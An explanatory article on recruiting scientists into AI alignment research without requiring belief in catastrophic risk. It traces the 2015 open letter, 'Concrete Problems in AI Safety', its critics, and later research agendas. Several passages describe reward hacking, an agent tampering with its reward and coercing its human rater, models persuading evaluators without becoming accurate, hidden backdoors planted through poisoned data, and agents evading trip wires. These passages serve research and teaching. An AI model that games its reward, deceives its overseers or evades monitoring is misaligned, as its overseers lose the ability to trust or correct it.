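# Recruiting scientists into AI alignment research without requiring belief in catastrophic risk

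## What does recruiting without belief in catastrophe mean?

Recruiting without belief in catastrophe means inviting scientists into AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended, without requiring them to believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The recruiters themselves fear that it could cause deaths on a vast scale or permanently escape human control, but they offer a technical problem, sometimes with a grant, that a sceptic could also find worth solving. The practice is a form of field-building, the usual name for deliberate efforts to increase the number and quality of people working on a subject.

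### Alignment and catastrophic risk

Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. This is difficult because developers don't write out the rules by which a modern AI model works. They choose an objective, and a training process adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model scores well on it. The model may learn something that nobody wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent's capabilities (what an AI system is able to do, as opposed to whether it does what people want) were intact, since it could still find its way about, but it was pursuing the wrong goal. The report uses "alignment" for a property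 of a system, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) uses it for the work of giving a system that property.

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control. Researchers set the threshold differently. A University of Queensland (2026) report on a survey of experts sets it at more than one million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The definition used here excludes purely financial losses of that size. Loss of control is the more contested half of the definition. According to Bengio and colleagues, it would require AI systems that are able to undermine human control, have a propensity to do so, and are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree about all of this, and their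 probability estimates vary widely. In a 2023 survey cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 AI researchers put the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

A scientist from another field may doubt any of those conditions. A physicist may suspect that current methods will stop producing gains before systems become capable enough. An economist may expect firms to withhold dangerous access because accidents cost them money, and a neuroscientist may see no reason why a trained network should acquire anything like a drive to preserve itself. These doubts do not diminish their expertise. Neuroscientists have spent decades inferring what networks of cells compute from recordings of their activity. Economists have a theory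 of how to pay an agent whose effort the employer cannot observe, and physicists are used to finding simple laws in systems with very many parts. The Alignment Project, a grant scheme run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave its first 60 awards to work in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science (Griffin, 2026).

A person can also doubt the size of the risk and still take the subject seriously. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. Of these, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. These figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements. Only one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, and they were specialists in AI, so the result is only weak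 evidence about physicists or economists.

Alignment's reputation, and not only its arguments, has kept academics away. In Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics wrote alignment off as "very fringe". The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compares the suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. Inviting scientists to work on alignment without requiring them to believe in catastrophe removes at least that obstacle.

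### What the recruit works on

Recruiters usually offer scientists a concrete problem, meaning a failure stated precisely enough that they can test a remedy on existing systems. Many such problems concern reliability, interpretability or oversight.

A reliable system does its job consistently under the conditions it was designed for. One common cause of failure is distributional shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the situations it meets in use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early list of safety problems for machine-learning researchers, describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that learned its habits in an office and becomes dangerous on a factory floor.

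Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. Suppose a model that reads chest X-rays does well in one hospital and badly in the next. Testing only its outputs could show that it fails without showing why. An interpretability researcher would examine the model's intermediate computations and might find that it responds to a label the first hospital's scanner prints in the corner of each image.

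Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise a system correctly when checking each of its actions or answers is too expensive or too hard. For example, someone who asks a model to summarise a 900-page contract can't judge the summary without reading the contract. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) explains one proposal, called debate, in which a second system, often a copy of the first, attacks the first one's answer, and the supervisor judges which side argued better. Relying on a supervisor's impression is risky, however. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them more accurate.

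That result is closely related to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its measured objective without doing what its designers intended. For example, if the cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision.

### Two motives and the relevance of the problem

Discussions of this kind of work tend to conflate the recruiter's reason for wanting it done, the recruit's reason for doing it, and the problem's relevance to catastrophe. Relevance here means how much solving the problem would lower catastrophic risk, if that risk is real.

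Recruiters are sometimes frank about their motive. When AISI launched the Alignment Project, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, warned that misaligned systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control" (Transformer, *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*). Recruits may have ordinary reasons. Saphra and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe, quoted in Transformer, explained why academics take up one branch of interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

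The recruiter's fear of catastrophe, the recruit's fear of it, and the work's relevance to it can each be present without the other two. Suppose a foundation that fears catastrophe pays a physicist, who simply enjoys the mathematics, to stop a photo-sorting program from mistaking huskies for wolves. The foundation hopes for a general lesson, but the work only improves the photo sorter, so only the recruiter's fear is present. If the physicist has the fear instead, and a photo company with no opinion on catastrophe pays for the same work, only the recruit's fear is present. Relevance alone requires a different problem. Suppose an accounting firm that wants fewer errors hires an economist who needs a job, and asks her to find out when an AI bookkeeper reports tasks as finished that it has not done. Neither the firm nor the economist is thinking about catastrophe, but if powerful systems might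 one day mislead their supervisors, a general method for catching false reports would lower the risk.

The word "general" matters there. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that two papers could contain similar experiments while only one presents its contribution in terms of future systems. The experiments are relevant to future systems only if lessons from today's systems carry over, and that doesn't depend on what the experimenter believes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that funders should be open to work that is not presented as reducing catastrophic risk. But they would count a project as AI safety if it aimed to reduce any harm from AI, which is too broad for a recruiter who cares about catastrophe in particular. That recruiter still needs a narrower condition, and can apply it to the problem being studied. Under UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, for example, a project is in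 scope if it aims to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, or to design systems that do not attempt such actions, and a researcher who expects no catastrophe can pursue either aim.

### Not requiring the belief, and three things it resembles

Recruiters can discuss catastrophic risk without requiring applicants to believe in it. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* tells applicants that future systems may operate in ways "we cannot fully understand or control", and offers up to £1 million to researchers from across disciplines. A UK government press release presents both protection from the most serious risks and more reliable AI for growth and public services as reasons for the same fund. An applicant who is unconvinced by the risks can still apply to help make AI more reliable. Other recruiters do not mention catastrophe, and people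 in the field disagree about whether they should.

The strategy also does not involve telling anyone that the risk is unreal, which a worried recruiter could not honestly do. Amodei and colleagues wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, but they took no position on how probable the scenarios are.

Persuasion is also separate from recruitment. Field's survey included a small trial of persuasion, in which participants rated the same statements about AI before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. Three texts warned about powerful technologies, and the fourth, a baseline, was an ordinary news article about AI. A recruiter may hope that a year of close work will persuade a sceptic, but under this strategy the sceptic's place on the project does not depend on it.

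### "Worth solving on any risk view"

Advocates of the approach look for problems that are worth solving whatever one thinks of the larger risk. A formula makes the phrase exact:

value = p × (value if catastrophe is a live danger) + (1 − p) × (value if it is not)

Here p is the reader's own probability that AI could really cause a catastrophe unless people prevent it. A problem passes the test if it is worth working on even at p = 0, where the first term vanishes. Few scientists have such a number in mind, and they don't need one to use the formula. Its purpose is to separate disagreement about the risk from disagreement about whether the work is worth doing.

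Forecasts give a rough idea of where real readers stand. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. By 2100 the figures are 2% and 10%. Someone may think the danger is real and still expect people to avert it, so p should be at least as high as a forecast of the catastrophe itself. A reader at p = 0.01 is therefore a fairly firm sceptic. A reader at p = 0.3 is well above the average AI researcher of 2023, but below the audience of the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which gave a mean estimate of 50.5% beforehand.

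Let both readers have present work worth 5 on some common scale, and offer them two problems. The numbers are invented.

| Problem | Value if danger is live | Value if it is not | Total at p = 0 | Total at p = 0.01 | Total at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching AI coding agents that cheat on their tests | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10.2 | 16 |
| Designing a shutdown mechanism for systems far beyond today's | 40 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 12.7 |

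Both readers choose the coding problem over their present work and the shutdown problem. For the sceptic, 9.9 of the coding problem's 10.2 units come from the case in which there is no danger, whereas the worried reader gets 9 of 16 from the case in which there is. If the coding problem were not available, the worried reader would leave present work for the shutdown problem, but the sceptic would do so only if p rose to a little over 0.1.

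The 10 in the first row must come from benefits other than preventing catastrophe, such as commercial value and the prevention of smaller disasters. Casper and Mindermann call worries about reliability and security leading bottlenecks to the adoption of AI agents, so progress on them helps innovation as much as safety. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, and a reader who sets p at zero can still want fewer such events.

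The commercial benefit complicates the phrase "any risk view". More dependable agents sell better, and someone who thinks catastrophe is close may regret anything that speeds their spread or adds to their capabilities. For that reader, the value in the live-danger column could be small or negative. Because the formula is linear in p, work that beats the alternative at both p = 0 and p = 1 beats it at every value in between, but beating it at p = 0 alone shows only that a complete sceptic should prefer the work.

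Passing the test also doesn't show that a problem is relevant. A better spam filter, worth 12 whether or not catastrophe threatens, passes by a wider margin than the coding problem. If it is added to the offer, the sceptic chooses it, at 12 against 10.2, while the worried reader stays with the coding problem, at 16 against 12. A field that takes in many sceptics and lets them follow their own judgement may therefore drift towards problems of low relevance. That leaves two claims to weigh, which could both be true: that the strategy recruits more people than an invitation requiring belief would, and that it causes drift. The more people a field recruits this way, the more their choices will determine what it works on.

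## Where did the approach come from?

The approach developed between 2014 and 2016. By then, people were arguing publicly about whether AI might escape human control, and many researchers who could have worked on the problem did not want to be involved.

### The argument over superintelligence

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more capable than people. That October Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", meaning a threat to humanity's survival, and that in developing it "we're summoning the demon". The University of Georgia AI Institute's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) credits Musk with setting off the alarmed articles that followed. The physicist Stephen Hawking issued a similar warning, and by December, according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from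 artificial intelligence* (2014), the media were "buzzing with concerns". Bill Gates added his own warning early the next year.

Many AI researchers thought this was nonsense, and journalists went to them for the opposing view. Fortune's *Forget the naysayers* (2015) contrasted the celebrities' fears with the views of experts who saw no threat to humanity. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* made the same contrast in its title. Andrew Ng, who worked at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

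The researchers' reluctance had roots in their field's history. AI had been through "winters", periods when funding and interest fell after grand promises failed. In Anthropic's video *Building Anthropic*, a co-founder of the AI company who came from physics recalls that AI researchers seemed "psychologically damaged by the AI winter" and treated ambitious ideas as off limits. He adds that nobody can worry much about AI safety without believing that AI could become very powerful. If he is right, asking AI researchers in 2015 to fear catastrophe meant first asking them to be optimistic about AI's progress, an optimism their profession had learned to distrust.

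The disagreement over short-term and long-term issues was narrower in practice than it sounded. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, watched all four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016. In her introduction to the podcast *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (Conn, 2016), she says researchers kept insisting that the talks should cover only short-term issues, but then described their own work, much of which concerned control, transparency and bias. Conn thought these would matter for advanced systems as well. This is one listener's impression, and her employer had a stake in the long-term side of the argument, but it suggested that people could work on the same problems without settling the argument first.

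### The 2015 open letter

The Future of Life Institute had already tried a similar approach. It held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015 and then issued an open letter. On 11 January, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, put the number of signatories at over 70. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), called for research to meet the requirement that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction". Its strongest term for what might go wrong is "potential pitfalls", and its closing sentence refers to "concrete research directions that can be pursued today".

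People who agreed on little else could sign the letter. Its signatories included Bostrom, Musk and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied the dangers of very advanced AI. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, also signed, as did Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI. Etzioni told GeekWire in 2016 that the existential risk was "just way overblown" and that an asteroid was much more likely to wipe out life on Earth. By the time the magazine of the main American AI society printed the letter, as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), nearly 7,000 people had signed.

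Signing a letter takes little effort, and the number of signatures doesn't show how many signatories changed what they worked on. The money that followed probably mattered more. On 15 January, Musk announced a $10 million donation for research grants in the spirit of the letter, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The Future of Life Institute would administer the grants. The institute's grant programme later supported Paul Christiano, a Berkeley graduate student who had signed the letter, while he worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

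A machine-learning researcher could agree with everything in the letter and still have no idea which experiment to run. The attached list of priorities ranged across economics, law, philosophy and computer security, and dealt with accidents only briefly, as Amodei and colleagues later remarked.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Amodei and colleagues published their paper in June 2016. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. John Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, and Christiano at Berkeley. One of their stated aims was to recruit researchers. Christiano and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) that many machine-learning researchers "have wondered just how much safety research can be done today", and hoped that the paper would inspire more people to take it up.

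The paper is about accidents, in which a designer has an objective in mind, perhaps only a vague one, and the system built and deployed for it produces harmful and unexpected results. This definition excludes deliberate misuse and attacks by outsiders, and it sets no minimum on the harm. It covers both a broken vase and a power grid that fails because an automated controller wrongly but confidently concluded that a region needed more electricity. A sceptic thinking of the vase and a worried reader thinking of something much worse can still discuss the same mechanism.

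Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by the point in the building process where something goes wrong. Much of the paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system, called an agent, tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. The designer expresses the goal as an objective function, a formula for scoring what the agent does. The formula may be wrong, or it may be right but impractical to apply often. Even if it is right and practical to apply, the agent may do harm because it has learned too little or learned from the wrong data. These three sources of failure lead to five problems, which the paper illustrates with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

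A wrong formula leads to two of the problems, one of which is negative side effects. If the robot earns its reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way, it will probably knock the vase over, because the formula doesn't include vases. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the room also contains sockets, walls and people, and no list will cover everything. A more general remedy is to penalise any change to the room, by subtracting an amount that grows with the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between its current state sᵢ and its starting state s₀. But the robot would then resist every change, including those that other people make. It would be better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is holding a heavy box when it stops. Amodei and colleagues suggest starting with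 a toy world in which an agent must move a block past a different random arrangement of vases each time, to see whether it learns to avoid them without being told to.

The other is reward hacking, which the previous section illustrated with a robot that disables its own vision so that it sees no mess. In a subtler version, a robot that earns a reward for each mess it cleans up may create messes. If its designer notices that clean offices use more bleach and rewards it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. Economists know this pattern as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming at it. There was already a real example by 2016. Researchers had used a program that imitates evolution to design a circuit for keeping time, and the program produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

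Scalable oversight is the problem of training an agent when the correct objective is known but takes too much time or effort to evaluate often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside a stray mobile phone, and it can reliably find out what belongs to someone only by asking. Asking about every object would make the robot impractical, so it has to learn from a few answers. Amodei and colleagues propose showing an agent its reward on a random 10% of its attempts and testing whether it learns nearly as fast as an agent that always sees its reward. They point out that a good method would probably be useful for reinforcement learning "independent of its relevance to safety", so even a reader who puts the chance of catastrophe at zero would have a reason to look for one.

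The last two problems come from the learning process. Safe exploration concerns what the robot does while it is learning. It should experiment with ways of mopping, but not put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Designers can program a robot helicopter with a manoeuvre that takes over whenever it gets too near the ground. This works when they know all the dangers in advance, which becomes harder as agents take on larger jobs. Distributional shift is the problem of unfamiliar conditions. A robot that learned to clean factories may use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash an office pet with soap because it has never encountered one. Amodei and colleagues want such a system to perform well in new conditions most of the time and to recognise when it is performing badly. As a test, they propose a speech recogniser that can detect when it is uncertain about noisy or accented speech.

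Amodei and colleagues say little about superintelligence in the paper. They cite Bostrom's book, then warn that starting from such extreme scenarios can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". In the conclusion, they say only that the risk of larger accidents "is more difficult to gauge". Yet they discuss several of the same worries in plainer terms in the technical sections. Under reward hacking, they consider an agent that tampers with whatever computes its reward, and note that if a person is part of that process, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. They propose "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that would expose an agent trying to cheat, and add that a sufficiently capable agent might see through them.

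They were also open about their interest in future systems. Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), calls the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". A sceptic who read this would know about that interest and could still work on the problems.

### Who welcomed it

People who worried about advanced AI welcomed the paper. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called it a "milestone" in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* (Krakovna, 2016) and said the problems it set out were relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. In a 2016 post with the same title as the paper, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on risks from AI, wrote that the paper showed what sort of research his organisation would be most excited to fund. Both had ties to the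 paper. Four of its six authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy, and its acknowledgements thank both Krakovna and Karnofsky.

The reaction from sceptics is better evidence. Jezebel's *Google scientists are tackling the most dangerous AI out there* called the paper "a refreshing break" from "far-fetched concerns" about AI, including superintelligence. Amodei told Baum that most of the press coverage was similar, with headlines about Google getting practical. He also said that Etzioni had told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Etzioni was still unconvinced about existential risk. That November, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued against him in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016), and he wrote a reply. He approved of the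 research while dismissing the danger, which is what the strategy needs from a sceptic. But approving of research is much easier than doing it, and Etzioni's remark is no evidence that he or anyone else changed jobs.

Eight years later, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the list and a broader successor, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, to introduce AI safety.

### Amodei's reasons

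Amodei gave his reasons in the August 2016 podcast that Conn introduced, where he spoke alongside Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. His interest in safety had begun with ordinary failures. At Baidu he had worked on speech recognisers that did very well on clear, unaccented American speech and terribly on anything else. Google's photo software had labelled black people as gorillas, which he attributed partly to training data that contained mostly white faces. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them "quite thought provoking". But he wanted to work between these concerns, on systems that people were building or would build within a few years, and to learn general lessons from how those systems went wrong.

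Amodei's main argument was about method. A researcher who suspects that a system has a certain flaw can test for it, find that the suspicion was half right, and try again. Amodei thought that science in general had gained a lot from this "empirical feedback loop", and nobody could run it on a superintelligence that did not exist. He described his disagreement with people who worried about the long term as tactical. He did not deny that the extreme scenarios might happen one day, and he was glad that someone was thinking about them.

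This defence would be weak if the testable problems were unrelated to the extreme ones, but Amodei claimed that they were related. He said that when he tried to work out what Bostrom was describing, he found side effects, reward hacking and the other problems on the list, only in a system more powerful than people. On this view, a robot that breaks a vase and a superintelligence that ruins the planet on the way to some goal fail for the same reason, so solving the first problem is at least a start on solving the second. The failures plausibly share a cause, but it is much less certain that they share a solution. Amodei and colleagues had themselves warned that a trip wire that catches a clumsy agent may miss a clever one. Amodei was careful to say he hoped that the problems people worked on now would "start to shed light" on the later ones, and that the work would be relevant if researchers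 did it "in the right way".

A year later he went further. Jeff Kaufman (2017), in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, summarises him as saying that safety work should be valuable as machine-learning research even to someone who doesn't think about the long term, because this keeps the work grounded and more likely to be useful later. Amodei's example was a recent project of his group at OpenAI, which trained systems by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better. A second model learned to predict their answers, so people could be asked only about the cases where the system was least certain. The project applied scalable oversight much as the 2016 paper had proposed it.

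Kaufman then asked why altruists should need to pay for this work, since companies already want systems that do as they are told. Amodei answered that work on safety and transparency is useful in the short run but more useful in the long run, so companies will do less of it than they should. There were also far more promising directions than researchers, so what got explored depended heavily on what researchers happened to find interesting. If so, a well-chosen list of problems could redirect a good deal of research with little work.

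The approach could also direct effort to the wrong topics, as Baum pointed out to Amodei in 2016. Amodei had described what he called the usual dynamic, in which interesting results attract people to a subject and some of them go elsewhere when it fills up. Baum replied that researchers do not always move to the topics that most need them, and that too many may crowd into one that is merely popular. People at OpenAI were already telling Amodei that they wanted to work on safety, but he conceded that his hope "may be too optimistic".

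I think Baum's reasoning was stronger in this exchange, though the evidence doesn't yet show that he was right. Crowding pushes people out of a subject, but nothing in the process Amodei described steers them towards the problems that matter most for catastrophe.

### What the founders said later

Amodei and Olah went on to help found Anthropic, and in *Building Anthropic* they describe how the paper came about. Amodei says, perhaps joking, that it began as a way to put off another project, which he has since forgotten. People usually talked about AI safety in abstruse terms, and he and Olah wanted to tie it to the machine learning of the day, which was "almost a strange idea at the time".

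Another founder then calls the paper "almost a kind of political project". The speaker is almost certainly Olah, because Amodei has just said that "Chris knows the story" and the speaker goes on to describe lobbying colleagues at Google Brain, where Olah worked. Many people did not take safety seriously, he says, so the goal was to collect problems that they would agree were reasonable, often ones already in the research literature, and to find credible authors at several institutions. He remembers talking to 20 researchers at Brain to build support for publishing. He says the paper "hasn't held up that well" as a list of problems, and that they were "not really the right problems", but he thinks it was important for building consensus that there was something real to take seriously.

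These people were recalling events years later, and their company has built its reputation on safety, so their claims about the paper's importance are somewhat less credible. The admission that the problems were wrong is easier to believe because it doesn't flatter the speaker. He does not say which problems he would drop, and his judgment seems too harsh on reward hacking, which has since become a practical nuisance in leading models.

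His account also shows how the list was made, which matters more than whether each item was right. Agreement among colleagues was one of the tests for inclusion. A problem that 20 machine-learning researchers found reasonable in 2016 was likely to resemble what they already worked on. That made it a good problem to offer a sceptic, but did not make it any more likely to be relevant to catastrophe. In public, Amodei had defended the five problems as small-scale versions of the long-term dangers. Both accounts can be true, since a problem can be both respectable and relevant, but a list that has to please the people it is meant to recruit will tend to leave out relevant problems that sound odd.

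### The complaint from the other direction

Some critics thought the list was too remote from the harms AI was already causing. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, of New York University's AI Now Institute, took three of the five problems and looked for a real case of each. Their short workshop paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), cites nothing later than 2020, so it predates modern chatbots.

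They chose two fatal car crashes as examples for safe exploration. In both, people failed to use a safety mechanism that existed and worked. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber on a test drive killed a woman who was crossing away from a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the operator, who should have intervened, was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review their operators' behavior but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In the other crash, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system, but he had come to rely on it too much.

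Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, which led to a lawsuit over the exposure of customers' private viewing records. They argue that a company may knowingly benefit from a system that harms other people. The definition of an accident excludes such cases because it assumes a well-meaning designer. They also point to harms that occur before a system makes any decision, such as those to badly paid workers who label disturbing images.

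The example given for scalable oversight is a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a Houston hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law blocked access to patients' records, so the system learned from official guidelines and journal articles instead. When regulators approved an important new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, the system could not adjust its lung cancer advice from so few cases. The programme shut down before any doctor trusted the system enough to use it on patients.

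There are decent replies to much of this. Amodei and colleagues did not claim that their list covered everything that can go wrong with AI. They name privacy, fairness, security, abuse and economic policy as separate subjects, and say that research on them has "both urgency and great promise", so the Netflix case falls largely outside their scope. They also say that methods for limiting side effects would not replace extensive testing. The Watson case fits the list rather well, because the designers could not measure what they really wanted to and used a substitute that failed. Investigators blamed Uber's safety culture, but the operator's inattention mattered because the software had missed the pedestrian, and better software might have saved the pedestrian as well. Four hand-picked cases also can't establish how often accidents have organisational causes, and Raji and Dobbe present their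 work as an initial investigation.

The crashes still suggest that solving the five problems would not be enough to make AI safe. Uber had a way of supervising its operators but neglected it, and it could have neglected a cheaper or cleverer method just as easily. The same concern applies to catastrophic risk. The 2016 list included plenty of work for reinforcement-learning researchers but none for scientists who study why managers stop checking on their drivers.

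## How is a catastrophic worry turned into an ordinary research problem?

The 2016 list grew out of work that machine-learning researchers were already doing, but a recruiter who starts from a fear such as "AI might turn against us" first has to turn it into something researchers can test. This means defining the feared failure precisely, finding a version of it in current systems, choosing a measure of progress, and building a small, simplified problem that keeps the essential difficulty. The problem then still needs funding, prestige and somewhere to publish.

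### From a fear to a problem

One fear is that an AI system will behave well during testing and turn against people later. A recruiter can describe this without mentioning superintelligence, as a system that acts differently when nobody is checking it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives two precedents. Volkswagen built cars that evaded emissions tests, and in one experiment simple digital organisms evolved to "play dead" while a monitor was running.

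The nearest equivalent in current systems is a backdoor, a hidden response that an attacker plants in a model. A face-recognition system that controls a door might work perfectly except that it lets in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Attackers can plant a backdoor by posting a few doctored images online, where a developer may later collect them as training data. Security researchers have ordinary reasons to look for backdoors.

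Progress is then easy to measure. The researcher counts how many backdoored models a detector catches and how many clean ones it wrongly flags. Machine-learning research depends heavily on numbers like these, because they let groups with different methods compare results and make it possible to see small improvements that add up over the years. Human judgement is a poor substitute because it is slow and expensive, varies between judges, and at universities often needs an ethics board's approval. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* describes benchmarks, or standard tests, as a way to turn alignment's conceptual challenges into measurable tasks. But researchers need to choose the measure carefully. If larger models automatically do better on a safety test, researchers can raise their scores simply by making models more capable.

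The model problem, which some researchers call a microcosm, should be much easier to study than the real one and still resemble it in the ways that matter. The best-known example in machine learning is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Researchers competed on it because methods that did well on ImageNet tended to do well on other visual tasks, and some later helped with speech and text. Few of the competitors cared about telling cats from dogs. To study hidden behaviour, Hendrycks and colleagues propose a contest in which some researchers plant functions in models and others try to find them. The first group can score the second because it knows what it planted.

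Contestants still have to find behaviour that ordinary tests miss. However, a person designed each planted function, whereas the kind of system people fear would have developed its own. A detector might learn to recognise traces of the planting and be useless against behaviour that nobody planted.

Research on adversarial robustness, which studies inputs altered to fool a model, shows how a simplification can come to dominate a field. Much of it assumes that an attacker can make only a small change to an image, one whose size, measured by an ℓₚ norm, stays within a fixed limit. The limit made methods easy to compare, but real attackers don't keep to it. Someone trying to get a pirated picture past a copyright filter can rotate it, and malware can evade detection without resembling any harmless program. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against focusing "too heavily on any one particular simplification".

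Even a well-chosen problem may attract nobody. Researchers often follow interest more than usefulness, especially where progress has no clear measure and a clever paper can succeed even if its method helps no one. Their careers also depend on conference reviewers, who are not very consistent. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted. Taking up an unfamiliar subject adds to the career risk, and a grant can make up for some of it. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on the AI company's model-training service and lists suggested questions, such as whether training can improve a model's skill at defending computers without much improving its skill at attacking them.

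### *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* is the fullest list of this kind. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, also worked on the 2016 paper, and they present the new list as a revised and expanded version. It has twelve problems in four areas. For nearly every problem, a "Motivation" passage explains why it matters and a "Directions" passage suggests what to do about it.

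| Area | Problems | One suggested project |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Rare events; deliberate attacks | Subject agents to random shocks that permanently change a simulated world |
| Monitoring | Spotting anomalies; honest and well-calibrated outputs; hidden functions | Plant a hidden function and see whether auditors find it |
| Alignment | Learning human values; acting on them; gaming of imperfect objectives; clarifying values; unintended consequences | Design agents that prefer actions they can reverse |
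| Systemic safety | Defence against cyberattacks; better decisions by institutions | Test a forecasting system on past crises, using only data from before them |

Calibration is an example of this format. A model is well calibrated if, when it gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. The motivation is that people supervising a model need to know when to overrule it, and an overconfident model misleads them. The suggested direction is to improve calibration on data unlike the model's training data, where calibration is hardest, and a weather service would want this as much as someone who fears catastrophe.

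An appendix rates every problem from one to three for importance, neglectedness and tractability, where importance means how much progress would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Spotting anomalies gets the top mark for importance and tractability. Clarifying values, which means working out what people would want after careful reflection, gets the top mark for neglectedness but the lowest for tractability. Another table marks all twelve problems as bearing on both nearer-term and future risks. If that is right, every problem is worth working on for someone who doubts the catastrophic risk and relevant to someone who worries about it. But these are the authors' own judgements, and they call their ratings a rough sketch. They add that a newcomer may do more good on a popular problem that is ready for work than on a neglected one that nobody knows how to start.

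Dan Hendrycks, the lead author, explained his strategy in the Alignment Newsletter. He wanted more than a third of machine-learning researchers to work on safety, and he thought that agendas concerned only with artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) would never attract that many. He planned to rely on "winning them over with interesting problems" and on making the work prestigious, rather than on philosophical arguments. He kept the connection to human extinction mostly implicit. He also favored narrower tasks, such as making models honest and detecting unexpected capabilities, over a broad call for interpretability.

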